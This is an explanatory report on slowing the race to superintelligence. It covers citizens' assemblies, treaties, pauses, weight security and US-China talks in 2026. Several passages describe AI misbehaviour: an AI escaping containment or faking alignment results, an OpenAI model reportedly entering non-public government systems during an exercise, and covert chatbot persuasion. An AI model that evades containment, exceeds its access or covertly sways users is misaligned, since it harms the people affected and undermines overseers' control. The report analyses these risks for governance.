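Taiwan held an assembly in 2024 on scam advertisements made with generative AI. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what the country should do, and chose 447 people to represent the wider population. Tang says they sat at tables of ten, with AI used only to facilitate, and that a proposal could advance only if its author convinced the other nine people. That rule favours ideas with broad appeal, though it may also filter out a minority's well-founded objection. A few months later, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made online platforms check who was paying for advertisements. Politicians were already under pressure to act on scams, so it is hard to tell how much difference the assembly made.

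AI companies have run several exercises of their own, which Landemore describes:

| Organiser | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to gather public views on AI |
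| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | How AI chatbots should behave |

Anthropic's exercise had the clearest technical result. The company trained a model on principles the public had suggested, and in some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. But the public had no part in writing the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it with help from outside experts and Claude itself.

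OpenAI's programme had even less influence. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* points out that the programme's grant recipients could only advise, and that their experiments weren't connected to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argues more generally that a powerful company's own board can't be relied on to hold it accountable. Nor can a consultation if the company chooses the question and can ignore the answer.

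Landemore reports how many people took part in these exercises but not how their views changed. These participation numbers are good evidence that large international deliberations are practical, but much weaker evidence that deliberation would improve people's judgment about superintelligence, which none of the exercises covered. Deciding how a chatbot should behave is also easier than deciding whether to halt an industry, because a company can correct a bad chatbot rule in its next model.

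Campaigners want governments to hold assemblies with more authority. One report urged the Scottish and UK governments to do so, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026). The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become central to international AI governance.

### Landemore's global assembly

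*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed involving randomly chosen citizens in decisions about AI. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argued for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

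They compare the race to a stag hunt, and think people are wrong to describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so the only reason to go after a hare is doubt about whether the others will stay.

The difference matters because trust can lead both countries to pause in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's game about a pause, a country that races alone scores 3.2, against 2.5 if both pause, so a country that expects the other to pause does better by racing unless monitoring deters it. Suppose racing alone scored only 2.0, because a country that won the race might lose control of its own AI, and Gan's other scores stayed the same. Each country would then do best to pause if it thought the other was at least 45% likely to pause.

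Landemore and Tang argue that to build that trust, countries need both verification and a witness that all of them find credible. They doubt that evaluators chosen by the companies, applying risk limits the companies set, could reassure a rival government. An independent assembly might set fairer limits, or judge whether an agreement treated both sides equally. But it couldn't tell what a chip was computing, so it would still need the inspectors and technology that a treaty needs. A more credible witness also won't be enough if leaders in Washington or Beijing believe that winning the race alone would be better than sharing a slowdown, because they then face a prisoner's dilemma.

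Landemore's August essay explains how a global deliberation could begin quickly. It would have three stages:

1. AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for different regions.
2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
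3. Countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

This order is practical because there will at least be a draft if AI advances very quickly. Otherwise, the slower stages can replace the draft. Landemore would prefer to begin with in-person meetings but doubts there is time.

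The result would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Landemore hopes it would gain authority over decades, and that countries refusing to take part would lose access to joint safety research and to chips on favourable terms. Those penalties would matter to a small country but would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

### Could AI distort the result?

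Landemore's first stage would depend on companies that have a lot to lose from the answer. Landemore accepts that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity and that the models would not be neutral. The essay cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models often gave more extreme answers than the average person surveyed, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. Their summary could make human opinion look more uniform than it is. Using several models would make some errors easier to notice, but a handful of companies would still control them all.

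AI could also change people's opinions before anyone recorded them. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, tested covert persuasion in a study of 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

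The small effect of secret persuasion is reassuring about everyday use of chatbots, but the larger figure is a problem for a consultation held through them, because every participant would discuss the subject with an AI. A shift of 21 points would turn a 60% majority into a 39% minority. People may hold firmer views about human survival than about an economic policy, and in a public campaign they would hear AI arguing for both sides. But a company could have a large effect by openly making its case to a billion users, and its opponents might have no comparable way to reply.

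Persuasion doesn't always make a decision worse, since people should change their minds when they hear accurate information they had missed. Organisers could test for distortion by randomly assigning participants to different models and checking whether their conclusions depended on which model they had talked to. An in-person meeting with human facilitators and published evidence would be harder to manipulate, which is a reason not to stop after Landemore's first stage.

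### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

The Statement doesn't define the phrase. Public opinion in current polls is much closer to refusal than to consent. Only 5% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to develop powerful AI faster. Americans' heavy use of AI isn't consent to superintelligence either, because people can use a chatbot to write an email without agreeing to superintelligence.

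A favourable poll would be weak evidence that the public consents to lifting a ban, since a change of wording can have a large effect on the result. A referendum would give everyone a vote and produce a clear answer, but wealthy companies could dominate the campaign. An assembly would reach a more informed judgment, but it would involve very few people. As Tang says, even a global assembly of 10,000 members would leave most people uninvited. It would be sensible to combine the two, with an assembly proposing the conditions and voters accepting or rejecting them, as in Ireland. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a set of "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic a decision about AI is. On any such scale, a consultation that its organiser can ignore should rank low.

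It is also unclear which public would have to agree. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Landemore expects regions to differ over rules too, with more emphasis on privacy and precaution in the West and more on development and control of data in Africa and India. A worldwide majority might therefore approve something that most Americans or Europeans rejected.

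A global assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have about 180 members from India, 170 from China and only 40 from the United States. This is fair if every person counts equally, but an American president could easily dismiss the result as foreign. Switzerland can change its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. A similar rule for superintelligence could partly solve the problem by requiring a majority of the world's people and a majority in each major region. That would protect regions with smaller populations, but it would also let a single region keep the ban in place for everyone. In countries without free elections or a free press, outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the public had agreed or the government had answered for it.

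Public support also does not always keep a country in an agreement. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, although polls found that most Americans wanted to stay. Support for an AI agreement would have more effect if voters cared enough to punish a leader who abandoned it. Only 6% of voters named AI as a top issue before the midterms, so few seemed likely to do that.

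## How do the treaty, the pause, public involvement and security depend on one another?

A failure in one of the four measures can weaken the others. Barnett lists fifteen things that could stop governments from restraining AI, from chip smuggling to a shift in world power, and notes which of them would cause or worsen others. Eight of the fifteen could lead directly to someone building a dangerous model, and eight would make governments more likely to refuse foreign inspectors. Those refusals could then cause limits on research to fail. These are one researcher's judgments, and they cover only failures. The measures can also support each other, and some conflict.

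### How theft shortens a pause

A country that pauses alone stays ahead only until a rival catches up, so it needs good security to gain anything from the pause. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead of its only rival and pauses for twelve months. Assume the leader makes no progress during the pause, while the rival closes the gap by one month each month. Assume also that stealing the leader's model would immediately give the rival all of the leader's ability, and that the rival has enough chips to use the model and build on it.

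| What happens to the weights | When the rival catches up | Share of the pause that has passed | Rival's lead when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay safe | After 9 months | 75% | 3 months |
| The rival steals them halfway through | After 6 months | 50% | 6 months |
| The rival steals them on the first day | Immediately | 0% | 12 months |

If the weights stayed safe, the rival would probably catch up more slowly than this. In Gan's example, where the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from what it learns from the leader, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. At the same ratio, a nine-month lead would last about 18 months, so the leader would still be ahead when it resumed. Theft of the weights on the first day of the pause would eliminate that lead.

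But a thief would probably gain less than in this example, because stolen weights don't come with the training methods and engineers that produced them. If the theft saved the rival only five of the nine months, the rival would catch up after four months, a third of the way through the pause.

A pause also makes a stolen model more valuable, because nothing newer replaces it. With a limit of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data, a thief who compressed a one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size would need 250 days to copy it. Normally the copy would be well out of date by then, but if the copying began at the start of a 12-month pause, the model would still match the best available, with almost four months of the pause left. To make the copying last the whole year, the company would have to lower its limit to about 0.7 gigabytes a day. But a pause also gives engineers time to strengthen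 their defences.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although models had leaked. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since a victim may never notice a theft and a government that stole weights would have no reason to announce it. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

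Stealing a model would also let a country evade a treaty. The MIRI draft relies heavily on catching forbidden training runs, but a government that stole a model would get its abilities without training anything. A treaty might reduce the motive to steal by giving other countries access to the models. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post whose author wrote some of the plan's text, says that everyone in the world could use the models built under the agreement. But a government that wanted to remove a model's safeguards would still have a reason to steal the weights.

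Security is therefore nearly essential to a pause by one country. A treaty can survive some thefts, depending on how capable the stolen model is.

### Would pausing first help or hurt the negotiations?

A pause that lasts for years needs a treaty. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) argues that individual countries can and should stop now, but that nobody can expect them to risk their competitive advantage for long while others carry on. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust.

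*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing are reasons for a treaty. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, and an AI that can defeat a great power's army could also destroy the country that built it if it escaped control. Like Landemore and Tang, Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would race only if it expected others to. This reasoning holds only if leaders believe in the danger as well as the advantage.

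People disagree about whether the United States should pause before it has a deal. Lifland thinks it should, partly to show China that it is serious. The signal would be convincing because a bluffing government would be unlikely to give up months of its lead.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. This view suggests that the United States would be making a mistake if it stopped AI development first, because China would get the American slowdown it wanted without giving anything in return and would have less reason to negotiate.

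The disagreement is partly about why China hasn't agreed to slow down. If the main obstacle is doubt about American motives, a pause that sets the US back should help, but if China expects to gain more by continuing, the pause gives it what it wants without requiring a concession. The country's first public response better fits the first explanation. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change if its own companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

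The two approaches are also more compatible than they appear. A country that stops training can still restrict trade, and a short pause uses up only a little of its lead. The United States could pause training for two months and offer to extend the pause only if China joined. It would lose more bargaining power if the pause had no end date, or if American politics made it hard to resume training.

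A slowdown without a treaty could also make the world less safe. In one of Gan's calculations, the leader obeys either a limit on monthly risk or a waiting period while the follower keeps racing. Both rules reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world as a whole, because they slow the leader most when AI is already very capable and so let the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. Gaining time late is otherwise an advantage of waiting periods, but it is a drawback if a rival is racing. The result depends on the follower ignoring the leader's example.

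### How the public could save or end a treaty

A government can negotiate a treaty without asking the public, but it may not be able to ratify one without public support. In the United States, ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so an AI treaty would need votes from both parties. Public support would help but wouldn't be enough on its own. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, although polls had found large majorities of Americans in favour.

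Domestic support matters more the longer an agreement has to last. Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections between 2029 and 2040. Astral Codex Ten points to two arms agreements that broke down. Russia suspended New START, which limited nuclear weapons, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The other was the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and abandoned it in 2018. Broader support in the United States might have saved the Iran deal, but it could have done little for New START.

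Voters can also end an agreement. In 2016 the British voted to leave the European Union, and their country withdrew from the EU treaties less than four years later. Barnett thinks medical breakthroughs could turn people against limits on AI. AI companies could encourage this with their own persuasive systems, and Barnett cites a case in which one company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. A referendum would make a treaty harder to abandon quietly, but would also establish that a later referendum could overturn it.

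A pause could in turn help the public get involved. Amodei argues that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would leave more time for the debate. Deliberation does take time, but his proposals would not provide enough for a thorough process. Ireland took about 19 months to get from the first meeting of its citizens' assembly to the referendum on abortion. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by only about four months. That might be long enough for Landemore's chatbot consultation, but not for assemblies and referendums in many countries. Governments would have to start the assemblies and referendums before a short pause began, or secure a much longer pause by treaty.

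A race to superintelligence would leave the public with almost no role. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country in such a race would have to work quickly and in secret. They think that even if it kept control of the AI, the resulting concentration of power would probably destroy the democracy the country was trying to defend.

### Secrecy against oversight and inspection

Security measures that protect training methods from theft also hide them from the public. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, written by a member of METR's staff, describes how this affected a METR report on the risk of losing control of AI. The evaluators had to link every question to that risk in advance, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could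 discuss them, and once the group could talk to others, they quickly raised points it had missed.

Plan A would deal with this by keeping the weights secret and making the research public. Anyone could read the training code and run the same experiments as the companies' staff, but nobody, including those staff, could access the weights directly. Outsiders could look for problems they had not thought to ask about, and companies would find it much harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to them. Planned Obsolescence admits that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

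Openness about training methods depends on a treaty. If the United States published its best methods today, Chinese companies could use them immediately in their own data centres. Under an agreement that monitored nearly all the chips, publishing a method would be less dangerous because hardly anyone could use it on a large scale unnoticed, though a secret project with a small supply of chips would still benefit from it. Until such an agreement exists, governments have to rely on evaluators who see the secrets and tell the public only part of what they know.

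Inspection creates a similar conflict between governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that an inspector who comes to count chips could also learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the kinds of security systems that protect the site. If a state used this knowledge to steal model weights, inspections meant to enforce the treaty would have helped that state break it. Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Real governments also fear losing secrets, so an agreement between them would be harder to sustain than the model suggests.

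This problem delayed arms control for years. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections, so the first agreements in the early 1970s relied on satellites, photographs from aircraft and seismographs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry also lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which describes these cases, treats full inspections as a long-term goal, but an AI treaty may have less time than these earlier agreements did.

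Governments could make inspections less risky by planning for them now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and ordinary data centres, so that inspectors would have less reason to go near anything else secret. Choosing a separate site before construction is much cheaper than moving the chips afterwards. Better security would also help, because it would make it harder for a rival's experts to learn secrets during an inspection.

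### Export controls and cooperation with China

Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Restricting China's access to chips supports a pause by prolonging the American lead. It also slows down a country that cheats. If the follower in Gan's example had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

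But export controls also make China less likely to cooperate. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the calls to slow down and the calls to continue as two ways of containing China. A state newspaper has a reason to choose experts who think so, but the suspicion is understandable when the people proposing a joint slowdown also want to keep China short of chips. The controls may also encourage smuggling, which leaves more chips where inspectors can't find them.

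According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks China might agree anyway because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This fits with Salib's claim that China won't accept permanent second place. Together, these claims suggest that a freeze that left every company where it was would probably fail, while one that let Chinese companies catch up to a shared limit would have a better chance.

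The United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips as China accepted more monitoring. The MIRI draft would let members buy chips from each other, which would attract countries only if they could not already do so. More equal computing power leaves less time to respond to cheating, so the monitoring would have to work before the chips arrived.

### Who would control the protected systems?

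*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government that helps companies protect their model weights from other states may want control in return. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI with general abilities. A single government project would be easier to guard than several companies, and a foreign inspector would have fewer sites to visit. It would also put the most powerful technology in the country under one chain of command.

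PauseAI argues that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country to control, even if it were safe. A treaty could make countries less tempted to centralise control, because a country that is not racing has less reason to combine all its researchers into one project. Under Plan A, many companies would run their models in guarded data centres that both the United States and China could audit, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them for dangerous behaviour.

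Plan A would therefore centralise the guarding of the chips but not the ownership of the models. This is probably the best available compromise, but the two governments that controlled the buildings could still agree to exclude everyone else. Other countries would depend on American and Chinese goodwill, because they would have what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" status.

### What incomplete packages would achieve

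Governments are unlikely to adopt all four measures at once. Most partial combinations would still achieve something:

| Package | What it would still achieve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Security without a treaty | Keeps models from criminals and preserves the leader's advantage | Rivals can still develop their own |
| A pause by one country, with security | Gains time for safety research | It ends or backfires when a rival catches up |
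| A treaty without security | Prevents large new training runs | A thief can use the best existing model |
| A treaty and security without public support | Restrains AI while current leaders agree | A later government may leave |
| Public support without the rest | Puts pressure on politicians and companies | Nobody can check what rivals are doing |

Security without a treaty is the most useful of these, because one company can adopt it and it helps even if superintelligence is decades away. But it doesn't make anyone slow down, and it might make conflict more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race avoids a serious risk of war only if rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't detect the project, or believe they could still win. A country that can steal the leader's model weights has some hope of keeping up. If security removed that hope and no treaty replaced it, sabotage or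 an attack on the data centres might look like the only option. The weights still need protection, because criminals could steal them too, so this risk is a reason to offer negotiations while improving security.

The more capable the AI a treaty allows, the better security against theft has to be. The MIRI draft would stop training below the level of today's best models, so a thief would usually gain a system that many people could already use, and could not legally train a much better one. Plan A would let companies develop AI as capable as the best human experts before pausing in 2035. A thief who stole one of those models could secretly use it for AI research.

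An AI system that could copy itself and acquire its own computing power would be harder to contain than a human thief. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses to an escaped AI, such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, but even these might fail. A treaty could prohibit letting such a system escape, but only security and alignment could prevent that.

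A treaty and security might be enough for a short emergency, even without public support. Governments have often kept agreements that few voters had heard of. But voters would notice an agreement that delayed new medicines or reduced the value of their pensions, and they would be less willing to accept it if nobody had asked them.

### In what order could governments adopt the measures?

To slow AI development, Leicht would first have the industry agree on what counts as a slower pace, and then on how to check it. The government would remove legal barriers to cooperation, make the rules binding, and eventually seek an international version. Binding rules matter because if even one large developer refused to join, the risk could remain almost as high as before. Singer adds that the science of verification is still young, so it isn't yet clear which checks are possible.

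The dependencies above suggest a somewhat different order, in which several things begin before the industry agrees on anything:

1. Companies improve security and governments start tracking chips. Both take years, and neither requires a decision to slow down. Public deliberation also starts here, because it is too slow to fit into a short pause.
2. Outside evaluators enter all the leading companies, and a law makes the common standard binding on those that refuse to join.
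3. The United States slows down for a limited time and offers to continue if China does the same.
4. The two countries declare their large data centres, check them from a distance at first, and then admit inspectors.
5. They agree to a longer pause, bring in other countries, and seek public approval for it.

Lifland would move the slowdown to the beginning and make it a full pause. Whether that is wise depends mostly on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing the equipment to monitor data centres would take one to two years. If AI could become uncontrollable within a year, waiting for the equipment would be reckless, and the United States should pause first and verify later. If uncontrollable AI is five years away, an early pause could use up the American lead before anyone was ready to negotiate or check a deal.

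Plan A puts the full pause last, when AI systems as capable as the best human experts could help with alignment. Until then, the two countries would raise a shared limit on AI abilities. Pausing later would let people benefit more from AI before the pause, but the agreement would have to hold for six years while models became more capable and each country had more to gain from cheating each year.

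### What alignment research would have to supply

The four measures provide time and control over who uses superintelligence, but they don't make it safe, so a pause can end well only if alignment research succeeds in the meantime. Researchers would also have to convince people who don't trust them that it has succeeded. A safety test that only the developer understands would not persuade a rival government to lift its limits, and it would give the public little basis for consent.

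In Plan A, researchers would first have to get useful work from AI systems that might not be aligned. They would rely largely on security to contain these systems. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Researchers would use the contained systems to develop AI they could trust to do alignment work without faking the results. They would wait until they had done this before trying to align a superintelligence, which could defeat this kind of containment. Astral Codex Ten expresses hope that they might eventually replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI whose safety they could prove. Nobody knows whether such a design is possible.

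The results must also remain valid as AI improves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one of Gan's papers, considers a company that pauses for 12 months and moves all the computing it used for capability research to safety research. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe would be 75% without a pause, pausing immediately reduces it by 60 percentage points if everything the company learns stays useful. If half of that knowledge loses its value as models advance, the reduction is 44 points.

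The same calculation gives only limited support to waiting for better models to study. If safety research triples in productivity as AI advances, but half the knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is about nine months later. Pausing then reduces the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately. The company could easily lose that small gain by misjudging the date. The percentages rest on assumed values, so they are weak evidence of how much a real pause would help.

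A pause also gives alignment researchers only limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would shorten that time, and the agreement might collapse sooner. Astral Codex Ten therefore suggests that alignment research should aim to succeed within a decade or two.

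PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and says that if it is, nobody should ever train superintelligent systems. The pause would then become a permanent ban, and better chips and algorithms would make it harder to enforce every year.

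## How far have governments moved towards such measures?

By early December 2026, no government had ordered a pause in frontier AI development, and no treaty limited how capable AI could become. Most government action that year consisted of statements and voluntary promises. The statements set out shared views without committing anyone to particular conduct, and a company or government can drop a voluntary promise without legal penalty.

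| Step in 2026 | Who took it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order on AI and cyber defence, June | President Trump | Binding on US agencies, voluntary for AI companies |
| Declaration on control of frontier AI, 21 September | Finland, Norway and others | Declaratory |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders | No force unless it becomes law |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 23–25 September | United States and China | Voluntary |
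| Order to use the term "super intelligence", 29 September | President Trump | Binding on US agencies |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Governments and AI companies | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain | A proposal |

Some older laws bind AI companies. US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But it doesn't limit how large or capable a model may be.

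### What the United States has done

The order that Trump signed in June lets AI companies decide how far to cooperate. It encourages them to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order does not authorise "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to a passage quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Even compulsory access before release would come too late to enforce a limit on training, because the model would already be trained.

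The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with what happens inside the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names six signatories: Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Amodei and Brockman, who signed for Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. The text fits on one page and asks for four layers of checks:

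1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

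Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But law and stock exchange rules require those checks, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

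The accord also sets no limit on how capable models may become or how fast, so a company could comply with all four layers and still develop AI at full speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in embedded evaluators, but both had promised this before signing. The accord would make more difference if it led the other signatories to do the same.

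The terminology order Trump signed the same day does have legal force, but it governs what officials call AI and doesn't restrict what companies may build. It may also make a ban harder to discuss, because a ban on "super intelligence" would now seem to cover ordinary AI in official American usage.

Sanders's bill would go much further. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. This is stricter than the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which would end once scientists and the public agreed. To become law, the bill would need a majority in both houses of Congress and Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January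 2027, when the current term ends. The bill is evidence of what some lawmakers want, but it is very unlikely to stop anyone from building superintelligence soon.

Trump has also repeatedly rejected international rules. When leaders gathered at the UN in September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute president's response to that week's meetings. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in November that regulation could hamper innovation.

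### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. That November, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes this agreement as the most significant result of a modest process. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

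Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of results, with AI seventh. The two countries agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in effect a hotline, and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

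The White House announced the same commitments but called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed on that term, though China's list uses "AI". During the preparations, the United States had proposed greater transparency and a system for reporting significant AI incidents. The hotline therefore came partly from Trump's officials, even though he said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

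If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, China's government might take it for a military operation and retaliate. An early warning over a hotline could prevent that. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the hotline, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would require an alert.

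The hotline also depends on a government knowing about an incident and being willing to admit it. Neither country can use it to discover something the other wants to hide, which verifying a treaty would require.

Trump was less enthusiastic about cooperation after the summit. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But his government kept talking, and later that month officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the November dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither topic.

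Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations.

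The talks could still become more useful if officials meet regularly. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thinks working-level contacts could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy alone would. But the same summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months, whereas a pause on AI might have to last for decades.

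### What China says it wants

China's government supports international governance of AI in general terms. On 28 September its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted a fair global system with a central role for the UN and was willing to keep talking with the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". Neither man offered a pause, a limit on training or access for foreign inspectors in these statements.

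Guo's earlier remark about "fearmongering" is weaker evidence against a joint slowdown than it seems. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. A government could reject that claim and still accept a slowdown that treated both countries equally.

The article accuses American executives of wanting a slowdown to protect their market dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Some American critics had suspected a similar motive behind the July letter. The newspaper's articles are not official policy, but the government is unlikely to object to this one.

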